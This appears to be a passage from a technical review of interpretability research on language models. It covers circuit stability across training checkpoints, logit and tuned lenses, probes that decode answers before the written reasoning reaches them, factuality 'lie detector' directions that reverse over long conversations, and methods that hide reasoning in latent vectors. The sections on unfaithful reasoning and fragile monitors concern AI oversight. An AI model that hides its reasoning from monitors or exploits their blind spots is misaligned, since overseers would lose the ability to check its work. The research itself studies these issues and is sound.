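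However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. The larger components are used for many tasks, and the circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Some of the similarity between circuits at different Pythia checkpoints could therefore come from components that almost any task would need.

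The scoring method also affects which circuit is found. With the Pythia study's method, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Li and Subramani compared this method with one that calculates the slopes differently, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23.

They also measured reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. With K = 10% and a stricter P of 95%, reuse was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task. Reuse then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training phase, it was between 19% and 26% on the name task and no higher than 19% on the others.

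This is compatible with the stability of the Pythia circuits because reuse compares different examples at the same checkpoint, not one checkpoint with another. A model could keep every example's circuit unchanged throughout training and still have low reuse if different examples use different components. It could also replace all the components in its circuits between two checkpoints and keep high reuse if every example used the new ones.

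The early figures need particular care because OLMo-2-1B was close to chance on most tasks for most of the run. A circuit found while the model is near chance on a task cannot show how it solves that task, and the high reuse may only mean that all inputs pass through the same general components. The later decline in reuse is more of a problem for the Pythia results, because if examples come to depend on different components, a single circuit for the whole task may average over several ways of computing the answer.

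### How firmly each of the four settles

Behaviour on these tasks settles early in training. The Pythia models learned them within the first few per cent of training. Accuracy on verb agreement had mostly levelled off after about 1% of training in OLMo-1B and 16% in BLOOM-1B. This stability depends on the training data. OLMo-2-1B's training ended with a phase of curated data and a falling learning rate, during which accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on two-digit addition and from 38% to 98% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

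The algorithm for the name task was in place after about 8 billion tokens in the Pythia models and lasted until 300 billion. This is the best evidence for a settled algorithm in these studies, but it comes from one task and one family of models. The final phase of OLMo-2-1B is a reason for caution. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main phase, disabling the largest name-task circuit that Li and Subramani tested reduced accuracy more than disabling random components did, by 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy. After the change of data, this difference fell to between 9% and 13%. The model may have changed how it does the task or become more sensitive to random damage.

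The roles of a model's components become only partly fixed during training. In the small attention-only model, each head developed a recognisable specialisation, but in Pythia-160m, which heads performed a given role could still change late in training. Larger models had more stable circuits, although general-purpose MLPs may explain some of that stability.

In every model Ge and colleagues studied, directions were still moving at the end of training, but after step 1,000 they moved slowly enough to remain recognisable. The researchers trained new probes for every checkpoint, so their results don't show when a probe trained at step 10,000 would begin to fail on later checkpoints.

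The evidence covers only a few families of open models, because most developers do not release checkpoints from training. The largest model in the crosscoder studies had 6.9 billion weights. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion weights, but looked for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion. None of the experiments followed a model through the later training that turns it into an assistant, which could change any of the four.

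Most of the tasks ask for a single word, number or letter, and small models can learn many of them. Tigges and colleagues expect that the ability to do harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may develop differently. The name task involves a short step that the model doesn't write out, but none of these studies tracked a longer unwritten calculation, such as the partial products in a multiplication, across checkpoints.

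## Readings across layers and across a conversation

Checkpoints show what becomes fixed during training. Researchers use lenses to follow how an answer develops from layer to layer within a single forward pass. They can also check whether a direction found in short texts still separates the same things many turns into a conversation.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After its last layer, a language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same three operations to the residual stream x_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

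p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(x_ℓ))

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "tea" and "coffee", and the lens gives them scores of (2, 1), (2, 4) and (2, 6) at three successive layers. The probability of "coffee" is e¹/(e² + e¹), or about 0.27, at the first of these layers, 0.88 at the second and 0.98 at the third. "Coffee" is already the top word at the second layer, but its probability is still rising at the third.

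Early layers may encode information along different directions from the last layer, and W_U then misreads them. The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a trained translation for each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts only the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), where p is the model's final probabilities and q is the lens's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If the third layer is the last in the "tea" and "coffee" example, the untrained lens has a divergence of about 1.2 at the first layer and 0.07 at the second.

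### When the top word stops changing

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The top predictions from early layers were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer came from the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. To test whether the lens favoured common tokens only because it saw them often in training, the researchers trained another lens that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the predictions from early layers.

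Some kinds of words reached the top rank in earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reached it at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. In factual answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token first reached the top rank at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. A token can lose the top rank and regain it, but counting from the last time it took the top rank gave a similar pattern.

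When early layers correctly predict "the", they may not have processed much of the sentence yet. If they predict "the" almost everywhere, they will be right whenever it is the next word.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies a stricter definition to newer models. It counts a token as settled from the earliest layer after which the logit lens always gives the final top word. In Llama-3.1-8B, 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The share was above half in five of the six models.

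Late settling limits early exit, a technique that saves computation by stopping the forward pass once the answer seems settled. According to *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), newer generations of models have less redundancy between layers and so offer fewer opportunities to exit early. But the paper also describes GPT-OSS as well suited to early exit, because its logits stabilise early. Both findings on GPT-OSS can be true, because the top word can change while the logits are nearly stable. For example, scores of (2, 1.9) and (2, 2.1) give nearly identical distributions but different top words.

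The activations can also keep changing after the output has settled. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied 24-layer models that classify rows of a table. For most examples, the predicted class settled early, but the representations kept changing substantially afterwards. For more than a quarter of the examples, the class did not settle early.

Some of that later change affects the words ranked below the top one. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, examined 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. They kept only tokens whose top word had settled within the first 85% of the layers. The second-ranked word tended to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on. In one example, "toy" settled at layer 44, "ball" at 45 and "ribbon" at 46.

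Lioubashevski and colleagues found much the same order in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so the order must come at least partly from the architecture. A word that stays on top through the last layers is therefore not by itself evidence of a learned decision. One possible reason for the order is that the top few scores are usually further apart than those below them, so small additions from late layers reorder the lower ranks more easily.

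### Choosing among fixed options

Multiple-choice questions make settling easier to test because they have only a few possible outputs. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the first half of the model raised all the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top ranks, but their order kept changing in the second half.

They checked the tuned lens result with activation patching, which doesn't rely on a lens. While a model was answering a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with options A to D, they replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a task where the answer is "positive" or "negative". Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options on top, which is good evidence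 that the lens had detected a real change in the computation.

Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, reports that in a Qwen model the average ranking of four answer options stopped changing at layer 25. The boundary was sharper when the options had letters or Arabic numerals than when they had Roman numerals, so it depends partly on the labels. The average ranking could also stay the same while individual answers changed, for example if the model switched from A to B on half of the questions after layer 25 and from B to A on the other half.

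### Removing and swapping layers

Removing layers is another way to find out what they do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Deleting the first layer, however, made the predictions almost useless.

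This robustness makes sense if each layer only adds to the residual stream, because deleting one leaves the other contributions in place. From these tests and several others, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

1. The earliest layers join word pieces and neighbouring tokens into whole words and names.
2. Up to about the middle, layers build features of the text. Probes improve quickly here, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
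3. In the second half, many neurons together raise the scores of plausible next tokens.
4. At the end, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the distribution becomes sharper.

They present the stages as a hypothesis with blurred boundaries. Later work supports parts of it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used interventions to show that models join word pieces mainly in early layers, in every architecture it tested. Lombardo (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, instead divides the forward pass into three phases, based on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the first phase, layers assemble a set of candidate tokens, and the share of positions where the eventual output is already the top candidate rises from 20% to 35%. The middle phase narrows the candidates,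 and the last converges on the output.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much layers depend on one another. They skipped a layer and recorded how far the contribution of each later layer l changed:

‖Δ_l − Δ′_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

Here Δ_l is what layer l adds in the normal run, and Δ′_l is what it adds after the skip. If the value is zero, layer l did not depend on the skipped layer.

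In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, although it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. When layers were skipped only at earlier tokens, those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. An intermediate result that the model needs again at a later token would therefore have to form mostly in the first half. Most of these measurements used ten school mathematics problems, so they could have missed rarer kinds of computation.

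Csordás and colleagues and Lombardo disagree about how deeper models use their extra layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation evenly over more layers. In Lombardo's analysis the spread is uneven, because the middle phase grows in proportion to depth while the other two grow slowly. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used more layers for questions with more steps. This is hard to reconcile with the studies that Pan and colleagues review, in which early layers retrieve the first fact of a two-step question and later layers use it.

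### Information a lens can miss or misplace

A logit lens reading is the output the model would give if its remaining layers added nothing. This makes it a good measure of how close the stream is to the final answer, but a poor measure of what the model is computing. In the 17 × 6 example, if a middle layer encodes the partial product 42 in a form that only later layers can convert, the logit lens may not rank "42" near the top, even though the answer depends on it. As with a probe, "42" could also rank high without any later layer using it.

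The tuned lens can also make the final answer seem present before the model has computed it. If a certain early activation usually leads to "coffee", the lens can learn in training to output "coffee" from that activation directly, whatever the layers in between do. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant that researchers have tried on Claude models, builds its translation from derivatives within the model itself.

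Ablation is one way to test whether a reading matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer token from the activations at four depths. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and up to 55% for a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model on a logic task. The second effect peaked in late layers, where removing the direction may only stop the model from writing the token. That would reveal little about where the model computed the answer.

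### Answers that are readable before the reasoning reaches them

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an answer can also settle from token to token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the final answer at every point in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three methods:

- A probe took a learned weighted average of the activations at all tokens so far and predicted the final letter.
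- In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning up to that point and reported which answer, if any, it had reached.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. For a question about the term "New World Order", its confidence in option B was above 90% from the beginning, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

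The gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the mismatch remained on the harder questions. Model size also mattered. In a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

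Some of the written reasoning did matter. On a question about Python, a difference between versions 2 and 3 came up in the text at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were also about twice as frequent per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not high from start to finish.

A probe that reads many tokens might assemble an answer that the model itself has not yet formed. This is a serious possibility here because probes that read one token at a time performed near chance. Forced answering is better evidence because the model produces the answer letter itself. It shows that the model could already answer, but it doesn't rule out that the remaining reasoning could have changed that answer.

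Another explanation is that the probe detects what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic task where the reasoning names several candidates before it reaches the answer. They trained two probes on the activation just before a wrong candidate's name, one to predict that name and the other to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 97% for the upcoming name and 22% for the final answer, where chance was about 19%. The final answer became easy to predict only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

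The result reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe was 63 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter when predicting the final answer, and 23 points more accurate when predicting the next letter in the text. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, it was 40 points more accurate on the final answer. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This supports Boppana and colleagues for easy multiple-choice questions, but the model, task, positions and probe all changed together, so nobody knows which caused the reversal.

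Han and colleagues also tried to change the answer by pushing activations along their probe's direction. This changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no causal conclusion. In an exploratory test, they replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%.

Interventions worked better on the choice of whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read this choice with a linear probe before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Pushing activations along the corresponding direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new choice. The direction therefore has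 a causal effect on the choice, but at the low end of that range the early reading often did not determine the outcome.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Researchers who use any of these probes assume that a direction represents the same thing wherever they apply it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", added either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers.

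If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, the margin is

Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other. With scores of 2 for the factual answer and −1 for the non-factual one, a question contributes +3. If the scores swap places, it contributes −3, and the probe now labels the false answer as factual.

The simplest way to cause such a swap was to tell the model that it was "opposite day" and add two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. This suggests that the direction had been tracking the expected answer, which is normally also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data, and the resulting direction no longer reversed under that instruction.

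The margin still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's behaviour also changed, with its accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

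Gemma had not written either conversation, but the effect was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two language models, the margin switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take these results as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight one. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but could not test the longer conversations there because the model was unreliable on those questions even without a conversation.

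The researchers used the same probe throughout these tests, so the direction stayed fixed while the positions of particular statements along it changed. The probe still separated true from false statements about general facts, but on the topic of the conversation its readings seemed to follow whatever the current role would assert. Other work has found that the representations themselves reorganise. Lampinen and colleagues cite Park and co-workers (2025), who saw the structure of a grid appear in a model's activations as it read a random walk across that grid.

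This is a problem for anyone who trains a lie detector on short texts and then runs it on long conversations. Testing the detector with a few science questions halfway through would not reveal the fault, because it still works on those questions. The test questions have to be about the topic of the conversation. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, since researchers usually assume that each feature keeps one meaning throughout a text.

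The experiments covered only a few conversations and concepts. They also measured activations after the answer was in the text, so they cannot show whether the factuality direction influences what the model writes. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along a direction before the model answered, and the same push had opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation.

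## Experiments that train away written reasoning

Researchers can teach a model to write out its steps and then train it to leave them out, so that they know which intermediate results a probe should look for. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simple way to do this, called stepwise internalisation.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Training starts with examples that contain a question, written working and an answer. For 34 × 27, an example might read

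34 × 27 = 238 + 680 (918) = 918

where 238 is 34 × 7, 680 is 34 × 20 and the number in brackets is the running total. After some training, the researchers delete the first few tokens of the working from every example and continue. Then they delete a few more, until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage the model has to manage without slightly more of the text than before, which is a smaller change than losing all of it at once.

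*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier, more complicated method. One model learned to write out the steps, and a second network learned to predict that model's hidden states from the question alone. The aim was to save computation, since writing out the steps of a five-digit multiplication took seventy tokens.

With stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Standard training failed beyond four digits. GPT-4 scored 0% on the nine-digit problems even with written steps, although Deng and colleagues gave it only five examples and did not train it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral 7B got more than half right without writing steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them.

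Later results on word problems were less encouraging. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with training on answers alone, stepwise internalisation raised GPT-2's accuracy from 19.1% to 30.1% but lowered Llama 3.2 1B's from 28.8% to 19.0%. They cite reports that this kind of gradual training makes larger models forget what they already knew.

### The values behind 34 × 27

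In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analysed a small network trained by stepwise internalisation to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The network had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 examples, about a thousandth of all possible pairs, and removed eight tokens of working after each pass through the data. It then solved all 1,000 test problems. The same network trained only on questions and answers solved fewer than 1%.

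Both networks read and wrote numbers with the lowest digit first, the order in which people multiply on paper. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the lowest. Then

s_k = Σ a_i b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

where s_k is the sum of the products in column k, r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column and ĉ_k is the running sum. The answer digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the rest is the next carry. For 34 × 27 this gives:

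| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 7 = 28 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8, 3 × 7 = 21 | 29 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The answer, read from the highest digit down, is 918. A model that uses this method without writing out the steps outputs only the last column of the table. It has to hold the products 28, 8, 21 and 6, the sums 29 and 31, and the carries 2 and 3 in its activations. It can't work out the first carry from the 8 it has written, because a running sum of 8 or 18 would have produced the same digit. It could calculate 4 × 7 again instead of remembering the product, but it still needs the carry of 2 to get from 29 to 31.

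Longer numbers make this much harder. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth-lowest digit of the answer depends on ten products and the seventh on all sixteen.

### The digits that ordinary training misses

The network trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. This pattern makes sense because the lowest digits depend on few products, and a rough estimate of the answer's size often gives the highest digit.

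To see which input digits each network used, Bai and colleagues randomly changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the logits of each answer digit moved. In the internalised network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the other network they failed to respond to some of them.

Accuracy on the training problems was also only about 1%, so the failure was not due to overfitting. Training for 60 passes through the data did not help, and neither did using a 12-layer network. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, although a flat loss could also mean a very long plateau. The same network design succeeded when the researchers removed the steps gradually, so the design was not the obstacle. Larger models may do much better than this small one, since Bai and colleagues cite Yang and co-workers, who reached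 95% by fine-tuning a model with 2 billion weights.

### How attention stores and retrieves products

In the internalised network, each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, at many positions in the text. Each position keeps the result in its residual stream. When the network is about to write an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. These connections form a tree-like graph, with the input digits at the bottom and the answer digit at the top.

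The third-lowest digit, for example, depends on the products a_2b_0, a_1b_1 and a_0b_2 and on the carry from the lower digits. At the position of b_2, one first-layer head attends to a_1 and b_1 and another to a_0 and b_2. Other positions hold a_2 with b_0 and the pairs needed for the carry. The second-layer heads then attend to these positions.

Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products. Their formula for the output of a first-layer head is, apart from a small remainder,

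αA_i + (1 − α)B_j

where A_i and B_j are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. This sum can identify the pair 3 and 7, but it is not yet the number 21. A non-linear step, such as an MLP, still has to turn the pair into its product.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to read the running sum ĉ_k from the second layer, after its attention heads and before its MLP. In our example, the running sums would be 28, 31 and 9. The probe was much more accurate on the internalised network than on the other network. Because the probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, it is unlikely to have done the multiplication itself. However, Bai and colleagues intervened on the input digits, not on the stored values. The evidence that the network uses the stored values comes from the attention patterns and the probe. Patching a stored value would be a stronger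 test.

The deleted text did not contain these running sums. In our example, the written working contains 238 and 680 but not 31. The network therefore seems to have learned its own way of organising the calculation, so researchers cannot assume that a model's unwritten steps match the written ones it started from.

The network also encoded the digits 0 to 9 as waves, much like the network that learned modular addition. In the final layer, the digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. Six wave terms fit these activations with a median R² of 0.99, and the digits' input vectors with 0.84. They would reach about 0.56 on ten random values, so the evidence for waves is convincing in the final layer and weaker in the inputs. The other network showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

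### Adding the running sum to the loss

If the missing ingredient is the running sum, then training a network to represent it should repair ordinary training. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_LM + λ · average of (z_i − ĉ_i)²

Here L_LM is the usual loss on the answer, z_i is a linear readout of a second-layer attention head, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written intermediate steps. It learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last.

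The network trained with the extra loss formed a similar attention graph, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the necessary digits at once, which no head in the internalised network did. The two training methods led to similar algorithms with somewhat different components. Both methods give the network intermediate results during training, either as text or as targets for the extra loss. The experiment shows that this help is enough to avoid the failure, but not that every successful method needs it.

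### The objection from number format

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance between interacting digits in multiplication comes from writing numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. If we put the products in a grid instead, everything that has to interact is close together. Wei therefore rejects the explanation that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits.

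For 34 × 27, the grid would be:

| | × 7 | × 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 28 | 8 |
| **3** | 21 | 6 |

The 8 and the 21 lie on the same diagonal and belong to the same column of the answer. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where carries move down one cell at a time. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

Wei used binary numbers and trained a network with 321 weights to apply this rule. The network takes the grid as input, predicts the grid's next state, and then runs again on its own output. After 15 seconds of training on numbers with 2 to 6 digits, it solved every test problem, including some with 4,096 digits, 683 times the longest length in training.

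This shows that multiplication does not need long-range connections in every format. But much of the work is done before the network starts, because the grid already contains every product in the right place. Bai and colleagues' network had to learn which digits to pair. The grid method also uses more steps in place of long-range connections, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. The grid is also a kind of written working, because the network rounds every intermediate value to a whole number and reads it back at the next step, so the computation isn't internalised.

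Transformers also failed on the same grid. They learned to predict single steps perfectly but could not apply the rule repeatedly on grids larger than those in training. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer reading digits in a line, which is how language models normally receive numbers. The objection therefore changes the general diagnosis but not Bai and colleagues' account of their own network.

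Wei also describes work by Qiu and co-workers, who raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining better training methods, such as reversing the digits, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers. Training without written steps can therefore succeed even when the numbers stay in a line, at least when their length is fixed.

### Why missing steps weaken the learning signal

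*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why removing reasoning steps makes learning harder. The paper studies a version of the parity task in which every input is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network must learn which inputs matter.

Suppose the answer is x_2 · x_4 · x_6 · x_8. With written steps, the model can first learn x_2 · x_4 and x_6 · x_8, and then multiply the two results. Each step combines only two values, which Li and colleagues call an interaction of order 2. Without written steps, the model has to learn an interaction of order 4, where knowing any three of the inputs gives no information about the answer.

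For a simplified transformer with one attention layer, they show that the useful part of the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/m^r, where m is the number of tokens in the context and r is the order. The noise from having only n training examples is about 1/(m√n). The signal exceeds the noise only when n is larger than about

m^(2(r−1))

With 20 tokens, and leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, this gives 400 examples for order 2 and 64 million for order 4.

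Experiments on 16-bit parity showed the same trend. As the researchers replaced more of the written reasoning steps with a vector that was the same for every question, much like a filler token, the number of training steps needed for perfect accuracy rose to 314,000. When they added a loss that trained the hidden state at the vector's position to encode the missing intermediate results, the number never exceeded 33,400. The added loss is similar to Bai and colleagues' remedy for multiplication.

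The added loss also helped on logic puzzles in ordinary language, where it rewarded hidden states that resembled those of the written steps. With all the steps hidden, it raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's accuracy from 77.9% to 95.0%, compared with 100% for written reasoning.

Parity is an extreme case because partial information doesn't help. Many everyday questions have shortcuts. For example, a model can associate the Louvre with Europe without first working out that the Louvre is in Paris and Paris is in France. Multiplication falls in between. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, a model trained the ordinary way learned the digits that depend on few inputs or that it could estimate, and failed on the rest, which fits the theory.

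*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with several layers can learn parity efficiently if the trainers remove the written steps on a suitable schedule. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and Li and colleagues' can both hold, because the barrier Li and colleagues describe appears when the hidden state fails to encode the missing steps. If an early stage of training has already taught the lower layers to compute x_2 · x_4 and x_6 · x_8, a later stage only has to combine the two values. On this reading, stepwise internalisation works because the model learns each hidden step while the text still makes it easy to learn.

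### Feeding hidden vectors back in place of words

Stepwise internalisation leaves the model no extra forward passes between the question and the answer. Coconut, a method that Hao and co-workers introduced in 2024, keeps those passes but removes the words. Instead of picking a token and reading it back in, the model takes its last hidden vector as the next input. In Wei and colleagues' notation,

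z_k = H(U_{k−1}),  U_k = U_{k−1} followed by z_k

where U_{k−1} is everything the model has read so far and H gives its last hidden vector. After a set number of these vectors, known as continuous or latent thoughts, the model writes its answer in words. Training replaces the written steps with vectors in stages.

When a model picks a word, it discards information. If it gives one next step a 55% probability and another 45%, the text can contain only one of them. A hidden vector could in principle keep both, and Hao and co-workers suggested that the model might explore several lines of reasoning at once.

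Training can be unstable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of latent thoughts in a Coconut model from four to five, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 12.5%. The latent thought vectors had become nearly identical. They mostly translated into number tokens, and operators such as + and − had disappeared.

Their remedy, SIM-CoT, trains a second language model, the decoder, alongside the first. The decoder receives a single vector z_k and has to write out the k-th step of the original reasoning, for example "12 × 3 = 36". Training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust the main model, which pushes each vector to encode its own step. The main model can answer questions without the decoder, but researchers can keep the decoder to turn the vectors into readable text.

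The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, including results for CODI, a method that trains the model's hidden states to match those it has after written reasoning:

| Training method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.7% | 58.4% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| Coconut with decoder | 44.8% | 42.2% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% |
| CODI with decoder | 42.6% | 56.1% |

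In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, CODI with the decoder reached 64.1%, still well below the 71.7% for written steps.

The decoded text has the same two weaknesses as the output of a powerful probe. The decoder might get only 12 and 3 from the vector and calculate 36 itself, and the main model might not use the step at all. The decoder also reads vectors that were trained to be readable, so its success provides little evidence about models trained without that goal.

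### Do the vectors carry the reasoning?

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026) tested this by replacing the vectors. The study trained Qwen3-14B on about 12,000 chess positions with written explanations in five sections. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves and penalised illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% in the main evaluation, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none.

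Kshirsagar ran the same tests before and after reinforcement learning, and repeated the later ones on 1,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of legal moves:

| Change to the four vectors | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector from other boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
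| Positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

With the average vector, which contained no information about the current board, the model chose legal moves almost as often as before. Removing the vectors altogether reduced performance by only two percentage points in the larger test. Replacing them with zeros made performance collapse, but this is not evidence that their content matters, because the model had never received such an input and often stopped producing readable moves. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shaped the weights during training and that the model did not use the vectors as a scratchpad.

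The vectors also changed little from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than the replacements, because two vectors with that similarity can still differ by about 14% of their length, and that difference could carry information about the board.

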